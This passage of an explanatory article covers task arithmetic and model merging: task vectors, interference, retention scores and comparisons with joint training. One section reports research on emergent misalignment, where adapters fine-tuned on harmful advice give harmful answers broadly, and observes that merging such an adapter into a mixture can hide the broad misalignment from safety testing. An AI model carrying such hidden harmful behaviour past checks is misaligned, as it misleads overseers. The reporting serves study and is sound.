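# How many tasks can be stored and combined by adding and subtracting model weights

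## What are task vectors, and what would a limit on them mean?

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on a smaller and more specific set of data. The process changes the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The network at the start is the *base model*, and a copy fine-tuned on one task, such as recognising traffic signs, is an *expert*. Subtract the base model's weights from the expert's, one weight at a time, and what remains is a list of differences as long as the model itself. That list is the *task vector*:

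τ = θ_expert − θ_base

Here θ is all the weights of a model in a fixed order. Adding τ to the base model's weights gives back the expert exactly.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "task vector" and the operations of adding and subtracting task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Earlier researchers had averaged the weights of fine-tuned models and found that the result could still work. Ilharco and colleagues separated the change in weights from the model itself, so they could add several changes to one base model or subtract one. *Merging* means combining several experts into a single model by operating on their weights, without further joint training. A merged model takes no more computing resources to run than any one of its experts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe merging as a mainstream part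 of language-model development that has its own toolkits.

Their survey also explains why a shared base model matters. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged. Two networks that started from different random weights will therefore hold similar features in different places, and adding their weights mixes unrelated parts. Experts from one base model keep its arrangement.

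The merged model is

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T)

where T is the number of tasks and λ, the *scaling coefficient*, is a number that researchers choose by trying several values on validation data.

### A model with three weights

Take a model that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Its base weights are (2, 1, 0). Fine-tuning on task A gives (3, 1, 0.5), and fine-tuning on task B gives (2, 3, −0.5). The task vectors are

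τ_A = (1, 0, 0.5) and τ_B = (0, 2, −0.5).

The two task vectors sum to (1, 2, 0), so with λ = 1 the merged model has weights (3, 3, 0). The third weight keeps its original value of 0 because task A raised it and task B lowered it by the same amount.

Suppose that task A's input is (1, 0, 1). The base model outputs 2, expert A outputs 3.5, and the merged model outputs 3. On task B's input, (0, 1, 1), the base model outputs 1, expert B outputs 2.5, and the merged model outputs 3. The merged model's output is therefore 0.5 too low on A and 0.5 too high on B. This disturbance of one task by another's vector is called *interference*. If task A's input were (1, 0, 0) instead, expert A and the merged model would both output 3, because τ_B doesn't change the first weight. More generally, *weight disentanglement* means that each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs.

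Subtraction, or negation, works the same way. The base model minus τ_A is (1, 1, −0.5), which outputs 0.5 on task A's input, as far below the base model's output as the expert's was above it. The output on task B's input also drops, from 1 to 0.5, even though the subtraction was meant to affect only task A. Researchers check for such side effects with a *control task*, one whose performance should not change. Ilharco and colleagues used general image recognition and saw little change.

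Subtracting τ_A from the merged model gives exactly expert B, (2, 3, −0.5), because it undoes the earlier addition. By contrast, removing a behaviour that the base model learned in its original training means extrapolating to weights that no training run has reached, so arithmetic alone cannot guarantee the outcome.

### Adding compared with averaging

Averaging the two toy experts gives (2.5, 2, 0), the same as adding their task vectors to the base model with λ = 1/2. More generally, averaging T experts is the same as adding their task vectors with λ = 1/T. This only halves each task vector when T = 2, but it shrinks each one severely as T grows.

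The reason is geometric. The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice the dot product of every pair. Unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular, so their dot products are near zero, and the sum of T vectors of length L has length of about √T · L. With 16 tasks, the plain sum lies about 4L from the base model. It includes each task's full update, but the other fifteen updates move the model about 3.9L away from that task's expert. The average lies about L/4 from the base model and includes only a sixteenth of each update, so it is hardly closer to any expert than the base model is. An intermediate λ keeps more of each update than the average does, with less interference from other tasks than the plain sum.

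Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, compared the sum and the average on ViT-B/32, a small version of the image model CLIP. The sum with a tuned λ was more accurate than the average by 4.3 points at 8 tasks and 1.0 at 14, but less accurate by 0.5 at 20. The shortfall at 20 is probably partly due to the search for λ, which used steps of 0.1 and so skipped 0.05, the value that reproduces the average of 20 experts.

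The √T rule holds only for perpendicular vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors of CLIP experts for different tasks are typically close to perpendicular, and speculated that this lets the vectors combine with little interference. The largest exceptions were among related tasks, three that involve reading digits and two that classify satellite images.

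Later language models show the same pattern. *ACLArena* (2026) reports on a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning in four domains, one after another. When the vectors are measured from the original base model, some pairs have a cosine of about 0.57, because each later vector contains the earlier ones. When each vector includes only the change from its own stage, no cosine exceeds 0.004 in absolute value.

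That is weaker evidence of easy merging than it looks. Any two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) explains. With n dimensions the variance of their cosine is 1/n, so for a million weights a typical value is about 0.001. Unrelated vectors should therefore be nearly perpendicular. Perpendicularity also concerns weights, whereas people judge a merge by behaviour. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured behaviour directly, on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They calculated how much of the change in the model's output could not be predicted from the two vectors' separate effects. The share was 0.1 to 0.5% for a code vector plus a random direction of equal length, and about 8.5% for a code vector plus a safety training vector.

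Many recent experts are *LoRA adapters*, which restrict the form of a task vector. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W + (a/r)BA, where a is a fixed scale. The *rank* r is the number of independent directions in which the update can act. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it trains 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. After training, (a/r)BA is the task vector for W, and matrices without an adapter have a task vector of zero.

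Adapters usually modify the same matrices, so they overlap heavily in which weights they change, but the changes can still differ in direction. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two adapters on easier and harder tasks from one benchmark of app use. About 65% of the changed weights coincided, but the cosine similarity between the changes was only 0.06 to 0.10. This is still well above the value for random adapters of the same shape, so the two had learned something in common. McClendon also cautions that the cosine over all weights can be small even when adapters overlap heavily in the few directions that matter most.

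### How researchers score a merge

Merged models are usually scored by *retention*, or normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by that task's expert's accuracy, averaged over the tasks. If an expert scores 90% and the merged model 81%, retention is 90%. The division makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but the base model's retention is already above zero before any task vectors are added. In the eight-task comparison by Wang and colleagues, the base model averaged 48.4% and the experts 92.8%, so the base model's retention would be roughly 52%.

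Retention covers *held-in* tasks, the ones the merged experts were trained on. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) also measures performance on *held-out* tasks, which none of the experts saw. A merge can reduce performance on held-in tasks while improving it on held-out tasks, so a claim that merging "works" needs to specify the kind of task.

The other yardstick is *joint training*, in which one model learns from the data of all tasks together. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), shows that adding task vectors is equivalent to joint training in the simplest case, where each expert takes one step of gradient descent. One step on task t, using all its data and a step size η, produces a task vector equal to −η times the gradient of that task's loss at the base model. Summing the vectors and scaling by λ therefore gives exactly one step of joint training with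 step size λη. From the second step on, the two procedures diverge because each expert computes its gradient at its own new position, which doesn't reflect the other tasks' updates. The leading part of the gap grows with η² and with the curvature of the loss. The proof does not cover the optimisers that people use in practice.

### Storage, combination and selection

"How many tasks can a model hold?" runs together three questions, and the toy model can fail in a separate way for each.

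*Storage* requires that some setting of the weights can do all the tasks. Tasks A and B require w₁ + w₃ = 3.5 and w₂ + w₃ = 2.5. The weights (3.5, 2.5, 0) satisfy both equations, so the model can store both tasks even though merging did not find a setting that does both. Three weights can satisfy three independent equations like these, but adding a fourth generally leaves no solution.

A real network has reached its storage limit when researchers give it more data to memorise and the amount it stores stops rising. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which have no patterns to learn, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test with adapters. One with 197,000 trainable weights stored 620,000 bits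 from a dataset of 1.4 million bits, and only 653,000 from a dataset four times as large. On a small test model, their adapters could store between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning.

So a storage limit exists and grows with the number of weights. Converting that limit from bits to a number of tasks is harder, because the number of bits a task takes up depends on how the expert learned it. Tan and colleagues found that, at equal accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information about its particular training examples as a reinforcement-learning method did.

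*Combination* concerns whether addition finds weights that work, given that such weights exist. In the toy model it doesn't, because the merged weights land at (3, 3, 0). The sign of this failure is that a merged model scores below a jointly trained model of the same size. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experts average 90%, joint training reaches 88% and the merge reaches 84%. Joint training also loses two of the merge's six lost points, so the other four come from combining by arithmetic. Detecting a small loss this way takes many test cases. McClendon found merging and joint training statistically indistinguishable for two experts, but on only 168 test tasks, too few to reveal a small loss.

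Another way to demonstrate a combination limit is to show that the information survives the merge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned eight experts, each restricted to changing its own random eighth of the weights. No two task vectors changed the same weight, so their sum contained all of them intact. Retention was still only 76.6%, against 77.0% for ordinary experts. Lack of room cannot explain the loss, since nothing was overwritten.

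For ordinary experts, Wang and colleagues recovered over 99% of the accuracy by applying a mask for each task, which switches off the parts of the summed vector that aren't useful for that task. This result is less conclusive because some of the recovered information may be stored in the masks. Each task's mask adds one bit per weight, which is a lot compared with a total capacity of about four bits per weight.

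Repairing one task by addition also hurts performance on the others, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues found in *HR-Merge* (2026). Their merge of eight image experts had a retention of 93.3%. For one task at a time, they took the difference between its task vector and the merged update, and added back the largest 10% of entries by magnitude. Retention on the repaired tasks averaged 99.1%, but every repair lowered accuracy on all seven other tasks, by 11.7 points on average.

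*Selection* is the question of whether one fixed model can perform every task without a label that names the task. Suppose a task C has the same input as task A, (1, 0, 1), but a correct output of 0. No single set of weights can produce both 3.5 and 0 for the same input, regardless of how many weights there are or how they are combined. Saving two task vectors and using a label to choose between them would solve the problem. A selection limit therefore shows up as a score that falls when the tester withholds the label.

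Testers often tell a merged model which task an input belongs to, without mentioning that they do. An image classifier ends in a *classification head*, a last layer that scores the categories of one task. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence*, point out that testers give the correct head even to some systems designed to pick the relevant task vectors for each input. They tested a system without this help on satellite images for which it had shortlisted several tasks, including the right one. Choosing the head with the highest raw score was correct in only 60.35% of cases. Weighting each head's scores by the evidence for its task raised that to 89.37%. Much of the failure therefore came from a poor rule for choosing the head, which a better merge of the weights alone would not have fixed.

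## How much does each task lose as more are merged?

The direct way to look for a limit is to merge two experts, then three, then more, and plot retention against the number of experts. Researchers have done this many times since 2022, and some of the published curves rise while others fall. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies average over different tasks.

### The first curve, from 2022

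Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks, including classifying car models, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits, then merged every possible subset of the eight task vectors. Merges of two tasks kept 98.9% of the separate fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Pairs merged from six T5 language models that other people had trained and posted online kept 96.7%, though the results varied more and some merges outperformed the fine-tuned models they combined.

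The main graph in that paper rises as more vectors are merged because each point averages over all eight tasks, including those whose vectors have not yet been added. The largest CLIP model in the paper averaged 64.8% accuracy before fine-tuning and its experts averaged 94.0%, so a task starts at roughly 69% of its expert's accuracy before its vector is added. When two vectors are merged, their tasks average 98.9% of their experts' accuracy. If the other six stay at 69%, the average over all eight is (2 × 98.9 + 6 × 69) / 8, or about 76%. Merging all eight vectors raises that average to 91.2%, even though the average for merged tasks has dropped from 98.9% to 91.2%.

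An appendix to the same paper averages over only the merged tasks, and there the gap between the merged model and its experts widens as more tasks are merged. The first graph helps someone decide whether to add another vector, but only the appendix graph would show a capacity limit.

### Curves for the merged tasks alone

*BYOM* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) plotted retention on only the merged tasks for four merging methods. Retention fell rapidly with every method as more tasks were merged. Merging all eight CLIP tasks into ViT-B/32 with task arithmetic gave an average accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 90.5% for the experts, a retention of about 77%.

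Of the 42.4 points that fine-tuning had added to the base model's 48.1%, though, the merge kept only 21.6, about half. The losses were also very uneven. These are the accuracies for five of the eight tasks, with the share of fine-tuning's improvement that survived:

| Task | Base model | Expert | Merge of eight | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 48.3 | 99.7 | 93.3 | 87% |
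| Traffic signs | 32.6 | 99.2 | 66.0 | 50% |
| Textures | 44.0 | 79.5 | 51.8 | 22% |
| Car models | 59.7 | 78.7 | 61.5 | 9% |
| Scenes | 63.2 | 75.0 | 63.6 | 4% |

Scene recognition had the second-highest retention of the eight tasks, at 85%. But the merged model was hardly better at it than the base model, so almost all of the expert's gain over the base model was lost. Retention curves understate the loss most for tasks the base model could already do fairly well.

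The 98.9% for pairs doesn't hold for every pair either. Jiang and colleagues split the car images into two tasks with different labels, fine-tuned an expert on each, and merged the experts. The merged model's accuracy stayed far below the experts' at every λ from 0 to 1.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) reports the same decline, but with a smaller loss at first. With two tasks merged, task arithmetic and TIES, the paper's method for resolving sign conflicts, kept nearly all of the experts' accuracy, while plain averaging lost about 10%. All three methods got worse as more tasks were added, and task arithmetic fell faster than TIES.

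### Why held-in scores can fall while held-out scores rise

Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, raised the number of merged experts to 24 and also measured performance on held-out tasks. They used images of objects in 24 categories, such as fruit, birds and tools, and six visual styles, such as sketches and clip art. Each expert learned one category in one style, for instance sketches of fruit. The held-out tasks were the same categories in the other five styles. For each number of experts from 2 to 24, they drew ten random sets, merged each set with eight methods, and tuned each method's settings every time.

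Scores on held-in tasks tended to fall as the number of experts rose, while scores on held-out tasks generally rose. Both trends levelled off after about ten models. Tam and colleagues suggest that adding experts increases interference but also widens the range of abilities available to the merged model.

A simplified calculation shows how one merge can do both. Suppose that every task vector is the sum of a shared part s, which is the same for all experts, and a private part p of length ℓ, which is perpendicular to s and to all the other private parts. The average of T such vectors is

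s + (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Performance on a held-in task depends on both s and the task's own private part. The merged model keeps all of s but only 1/T of that private part, so performance on the task falls with each added expert. Only s helps on a held-out task, and the private parts act as noise. Their combined length is ℓ/√T, which shrinks as T grows, so performance on held-out tasks improves.

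The values in this arithmetic also level off at about the right number of experts. Going from 2 experts to 10 cuts the private share from 50% to 10% and the noise from 0.71ℓ to 0.32ℓ, while going from 10 to 24 cuts them only to about 4% and 0.20ℓ. Real task vectors don't divide this neatly, and most of the eight methods do more than average the weights. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the held-in curve may flatten because most of the private knowledge has already gone, so a flat stretch doesn't show that merging more experts is safe.

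Part of the rise on held-out images may also come from covering more categories. If those images span all 24 categories, two merged experts were trained on only two of them, and each added expert covers one more. That would be the same averaging effect as in the 2022 graph.

The rise in held-out scores also depends on the experts having something useful in common. Tam and colleagues merged five language experts, each trained on a different task in a different language, and tested the result on new pairings of task and language. Most of the merging methods scored below the base model. Recognising a sketched bird is closely related to recognising a painted one, but learning to answer questions in English apparently helps little with answering them in Arabic.

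### Adapters that hold documents

Storing a document is a harder test than learning a classification task, because the facts in one document mostly don't help answer questions about another. Nearly everything learned from each document is therefore private, in the terms of the calculation above.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained a separate LoRA adapter on each of 15 recent machine-learning papers, then tested the model with 450 questions about them. The model had to answer from its weights alone, and another language model graded the answers. The researchers merged one to five adapters with TIES and always included the ones the questions called for, so that any decline would come from merging and not from choosing the wrong adapter. Answers were best with one adapter and got steadily worse with each one added.

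Merging more adapters can still help when it's unclear which one is needed. In a separate test on long stories and articles, Back and colleagues trained one adapter per passage and used a search step to pick the most likely adapters for each question. On a multiple-choice reading test, Qwen3-8B scored 46.3% with the top three merged and 39.5% with the top one alone. Merging three diluted each adapter but made it more likely that the right one was included.

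Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, followed the decline further, with adapters of an unusual origin. A *hypernetwork* is a network whose output is the weights of another network. The two that they used read a passage and produce a LoRA adapter for it in one pass, with no fine-tuning. One, Doc-to-LoRA, made adapters for Gemma-2-2B, and the other, SHINE, made them for Qwen3-8B. The researchers drew sets of 2, 5 or 10 encyclopedia passages, merged the adapters of each set into one, and asked questions about every passage in the set. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100:

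| Method | Gemma: 2 | 5 | 10 | Qwen: 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each passage | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |
| Average, cut back to the original rank | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Plain sum, with all ranks kept | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Latent Merger, the paper's method, combines the hypernetwork's internal summaries of the passages before turning the result into an adapter. It did better than ordinary merging, but its curve has the same shape. In another test, with 50 passages, the Gemma merge retained almost nothing of them, scoring 13.0, against 68.0 for separate adapters and 10.6 for the model with no adapter. The Qwen merge retained more, scoring 21.5, against 54.8 for separate adapters and 5.0 with none. Part of the decline beyond five passages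 may be because the method was trained only on sets of two to five.

The plain sum fails because SHINE's adapters nearly all point the same way, with an average cosine of 0.89. Ordinary fine-tuning on single passages produced adapters that were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.025 or less. Five perpendicular vectors of length L sum to a length of 2.2L, but five with cosines of 0.89 sum to about 4.8L, and ten to about 9.5L. The merged update is then many times longer than any update the model is meant to receive.

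Excess length explains just part of the loss. When Yang and colleagues scaled the sum back to the length of a typical single adapter, Qwen's score on ten passages recovered only to 21.7.

They describe the fixed rank of the merged adapter as a possible capacity bottleneck, but their results count against rank as the main cause. The plain sum keeps the full rank of every adapter, so an adapter made from ten passages has ten times the usual rank, yet it did worse than the compressed versions. On Gemma with two passages, averaging at full rank scored 24.1, while cutting that average back to half the rank scored 48.5. Extra rank didn't help when the adapters interfered with each other. The experiment can't rule out a storage limit, because it didn't compare the merged adapters with a single adapter trained on all ten passages.

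### Which abilities fade first

An average over tasks counts only the ability each expert was trained for, but fine-tuning often produces other abilities that nobody trained for. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, call these abilities *emergent* and compare how well trained and emergent abilities survive a merge.

Their main example is *emergent misalignment*. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad advice, such as harmful medical answers (the trained behaviour), may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions (the emergent behaviour). Zhou and Rodolà took four adapters of this kind, two trained on medical advice and two on financial advice, and mixed each with a harmless adapter in varying proportions. They first rescaled the harmless adapter to the same length as the misaligned one, so in a 60:40 mix the misaligned adapter contributes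 60% of its update.

The broad, emergent behaviour faded before the narrow, trained one. For the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B, a 60:40 mix kept 37% of the trained behaviour but only 10% of the emergent behaviour. In 28 comparisons across the four adapters and seven proportions, the trained behaviour survived significantly better in 22 and the emergent behaviour in none. The other six showed no significant difference, and mostly came from mixes so weak that little had changed or so strong that both behaviours had nearly vanished.

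To find out why, they deleted random entries from an adapter without mixing in anything else. With 60% of the entries left, the trained behaviour still appeared at roughly 30% of its original rate on Qwen and 20% on a Llama model, while the emergent behaviour never exceeded about 10%. The trained behaviour seems to be stored more redundantly, so it can survive more damage.

In safety testing, someone who merges a suspect adapter into a larger mixture and then checks for broad misalignment may find none, even though much of the narrow harmful behaviour remains.

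An emergent behaviour mostly survives merging if both adapters carry it. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with the financial one, the result kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment in every proportion they tried. At equal shares on Qwen it kept 95%, compared with 1% when the partner was harmless. The broad misalignment acts like the shared part s in the calculation above, which averaging leaves intact. All of these merges involved just two adapters, so they show the order in which behaviours are lost but not the maximum number of adapters that can be merged.

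### The comparison with joint training

A falling curve alone can't separate a storage limit from a combination limit, but a comparison with joint training at the same model size can. Yadav and colleagues made that comparison in five settings. The best merge in each was TIES with settings tuned on validation data:

| Model | Tasks | Experts | Joint training | Best merge | Joint training's lead over merge |
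|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (images) | 8 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 15.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 8 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 86.0 | 7.5 |
| T5-base (text) | 7 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 73.9 | 9.7 |
| T5-large (text) | 7 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 | 11.2 |
| T0-3B with (IA)³ (text) | 11 | 71.4 | 73.1 | 66.4 | 6.7 |

For ViT-B/32, joint training shows that the model's 113 million weights can perform all eight tasks at 98% of the experts' accuracy. The merge reached 81%. Lack of room can account for at most 1.6 of the 16.9 points the merge lost, since joint training lost only that much with the same number of weights. The remaining 15.3 points were lost in combining the tasks, so storage was not the main limit. Selection doesn't explain the difference either, because the joint model and the merge were evaluated on the same test.

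The last row shows the same pattern with far fewer adjustable weights. It uses (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and learns only a set of multipliers for its internal signals. One set trained on all eleven tasks did better than eleven separate sets, so a single set can hold all the tasks without loss. Merging the separate sets still lost five points against the experts.

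Yadav and colleagues then merged the separate experts for the same eleven tasks again, but took the sign of each change, up or down, from the jointly trained model. The score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. This method isn't practical, because it requires the joint training that merging is meant to avoid. But the result shows that the experts' changes contained most of what a good combined model needed, and that the original merge got many of the signs wrong.

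Storing extra parameters for each task can make up for accuracy lost in merging. For each of the eight image tasks, Jiang and colleagues kept the largest 10% of the differences between the expert and the merged model, and added them back when testing that task. Average accuracy on ViT-B/32 rose from 69.7% to 88.4%. The method required 204 million parameters in total and a label to select which differences to apply. Joint training reached 88.9% with 113 million parameters.

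Joint training can produce abilities that no weighted sum of the experts fully recovers. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that let a language model answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter was trained to classify that activity, a second to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. The jointly trained adapter also had an emergent ability to extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, and it succeeded in 23.7% of attempts. The single-task adapters succeeded in at most 9.5%, and merges of the two in at most 12.6%. The best merge recovered 84% of the joint adapter's trained classification ability but only 53% of its emergent ability.

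The merged model falls short because training on both tasks together produces changes that neither expert contains. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the two single-task updates that came closest to the joint update. On Qwen3-8B, it captured 37% of the joint update's squared length, and letting the proportions vary across the network raised this only to 40%. The other 60% or so was in directions that neither expert had moved in. As they added this missing part back in stages, the secret-word score rose almost linearly to the full 23.7%. The two experts' updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08, so little of this loss comes from one task overwriting another.

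Joint training has its own failures, so its score is only a lower bound on what the weights can hold. In Tam and colleagues' image-generation tests, many merging methods beat joint training on both held-in and held-out tasks. A good joint score at eight tasks also doesn't show at how many tasks the weights would run out of room.

Back and colleagues did reach that point with a single adapter. They trained adapters on invented phone books, where learning one entry doesn't help with the others. At a fixed rank, recall got worse as the phone book grew, and adapters of lower rank failed sooner. One large adapter trained on a whole phone book of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) was saturated. Several small adapters with the same total number of trainable weights, each trained on a slice of the book, still recalled it accurately as long as the tester always switched on the right one. On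 the research-paper questions, where a search step had to choose the adapter, the separate adapters could do worse than a single adapter trained on all the papers.

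## Why does adding one task's weights disturb another?

In the comparisons with joint training, most of the drop in performance came from adding the tasks' updates together. Addition does not restrict an update to inputs from its own task, so the merged network applies every task's update to every input.

### Interference in one layer

Most of a network's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of d numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix W. Let Δ_t be the part of task t's vector that belongs to this layer. The merged layer is W_base + λ(Δ₁ + … + Δ_T), and its output for an input x from task 1 is

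W_base x + λΔ₁x + λ(Δ₂x + … + Δ_T x)

Here W_base x is the base model's output, λΔ₁x is the change that task 1 needs, and the bracketed terms are interference. In the three-weight model, multiplying τ_B by task A's input (1, 0, 1) gives −0.5, the amount by which the merged output fell short of expert A's.

Interference disappears only if Δ_j x = 0 for every other task j and every input x of task 1. This condition depends on the inputs, so comparing the updates alone can't show whether it holds. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs can have two updates, Δ₁ and Δ₂. Δ₁ turns the input (1, 0) into the output (1, 0), Δ₂ turns the same input into (0, 1), and both turn (0, 1) into zero. As lists of four weights, the updates are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). They are perpendicular and change different weights, so their signs can't conflict. Yet on the input (1, 0), Δ₂ moves the output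 as far as Δ₁ does. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, make the same objection to merging methods that use only the weights.

### An estimate for random directions

An update of rank r responds to r directions of the input and ignores the rest. For a rough estimate of how many updates one layer can take, suppose that:

- each task's inputs lie within the r directions that its own update responds to,
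- different tasks' directions are random and unrelated,
- every update amplifies what it responds to by the same factor.

An unrelated update then picks up, on average, a fraction r/d of an input's squared length, or *power*. The disturbances from T − 1 such updates point in unrelated directions, so their powers add:

interference power / signal power ≈ (T − 1) · r / d

The scaling coefficient λ multiplies both the signal and the interference, so no choice of λ improves their ratio. For a layer of width 1,000 and updates of rank 1, the interference has 1% of the signal's power at 11 tasks and 100% at 1,001. At 1% of the power, the interference is a shift one tenth as long as the signal. *LoRI* (2025) uses the same property of high-dimensional spaces to argue that its adapters are almost orthogonal with high probability and should hardly interfere.

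To remove interference completely, each task needs r input directions that no other task's update responds to, where r is the rank of its update. A layer of width d has only d independent directions, so the number of tasks T times r can be at most d. A layer of width 1,000 can therefore hold at most 1,000 tasks at rank 1, or 62 at rank 16.

A square layer of width d has d² weights. At a fixed rank r, the number of separable tasks T grows with the square root of the number of weights, so doubling the number of tasks takes four times as many weights. Tolerating some interference doesn't change this. If interference can reach 10% of the signal, T can be about 1 + 0.1 · d/r, which still grows linearly with d. In the memorisation experiments, storage grew in proportion to the number of weights. If the estimate is even roughly right, enlarging a model therefore increases its storage capacity faster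 than the number of tasks that can be combined by addition.

This is an idealised estimate for one layer. A real network stacks many layers with non-linear steps between them, and a classifier's accuracy falls only when a disturbance is large enough to change the top category. The formula also fits full fine-tuning badly, because that method doesn't restrict the rank. With r = d, interference from a second task would already equal the signal, yet the pairs of image experts that Ilharco and colleagues merged kept 98.9% of their accuracy. Perhaps those updates act mainly in a few directions, or perhaps the classifiers can tolerate large disturbances.

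### Why real tasks interfere sooner

Photographs of cars and photographs of street signs both contain edges, colours and sky, and a network represents these with the same internal features, so real inputs don't point in random directions.

Training carries this overlap into the weights because each step of gradient descent changes a linear layer by an error multiplied by the current input. The finished update therefore responds to the training inputs and to anything similar. If a typical input of task 1 has a cosine of ρ with the inputs behind another task's rank-1 update, that update responds to a fraction ρ² of the input's power. For random directions in a layer of width 1,000, ρ² averages 0.001, and interference matches the signal at about 1,001 tasks. With ρ = 0.3, ρ² is 0.09, and this happens at about 12 tasks. If the other updates also push the output in a common direction, the lengths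 of those pushes add instead of their powers, and interference matches the signal at four or five tasks.

Zhang and Zhou checked whether real features leave any directions unused. They fed samples from a task to the language model RoBERTa-large and counted how many independent directions its internal features covered. The count typically equalled the number of samples, so each new sample added a new direction. An update that has no effect on any of another task's inputs therefore generally doesn't exist. An update can only favour the directions in which those inputs vary least, and their own method starts training from those directions.

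They also merged eight LoRA experts for language-understanding tasks by task arithmetic. The average score fell from 88.1 to 70.0 on RoBERTa-large and from 86.4 to 53.0 on T5-large. On RoBERTa-large, the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 68.8 to 18.6, while the score for spotting duplicate questions fell only from 89.4 to 82.8. RoBERTa-large's layers are 1,024 wide, so even at rank 16, the random estimate of interference from seven other tasks is about 11% of the signal. Disturbances build up over many layers, so the scores don't test this estimate directly, but losses of that size suggest more overlap than chance would produce.

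In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove, for a linear approximation of the network, that tasks don't interfere if they depend on entirely separate internal features. A model might, for instance, use one set of features to classify cars and another to read digits. They acknowledge that real tasks often share features. When they do, the second task's vector changes a feature that affects the first task's output, so it almost certainly disturbs the first task.

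They report that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular to each other, and take this as a sign that pre-training separates features. This is weak evidence, because random columns of that length would also be nearly perpendicular.

### Weight disentanglement

Weight disentanglement, introduced earlier, is the counterpart of the condition Δ_j x = 0 for a whole network, and it doesn't assume linearity. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give it an exact definition. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. The network is disentangled for a set of tasks if

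f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_base + λ_iτ_i) when x belongs to task i,

and if the output equals f(x; θ_base) when x belongs to none of the tasks. In words, the merged model treats each task's inputs exactly as if it contained only that task's vector. The definition requires that no two tasks share inputs. It therefore excludes tasks like A and C in the toy example, which demand different outputs for the same input.

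No real network meets the definition exactly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a pair of tasks departs from it. Their *disentanglement error* is

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = P₁(the prediction changes) + P₂(the prediction changes)

P₁ is the share of task 1's inputs that the model with both vectors classifies differently from the model with only λ₁τ₁, and P₂ is the corresponding share for task 2. If adding the other vector changed 3% of the predictions on one task and 5% on the other, the error would be 0.08. The measure counts changed predictions, whether or not they were correct before, so a model can be perfectly disentangled and still perform badly if its experts were bad.

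On a grid of coefficients from −3 to 3, the error for several pairs of image tasks on CLIP's ViT-B/32 was small around the base model and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best λ is usually below 1. In a real network, a smaller coefficient keeps the merged model in the region where the tasks remain fairly separate, even though it doesn't improve the ratio of interference to signal in a linear layer.

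Disentanglement comes from pre-training and isn't a general property of large networks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took a ViT-B/32 with random initial weights and fine-tuned copies of it on the same eight tasks. The fine-tuned copies averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the model made by adding their task vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. How pre-training produces disentanglement is still an open question, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025).

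### What linearised models retain

One early explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them. In that case,

f(x; θ_base + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + τ · ∇f(x)

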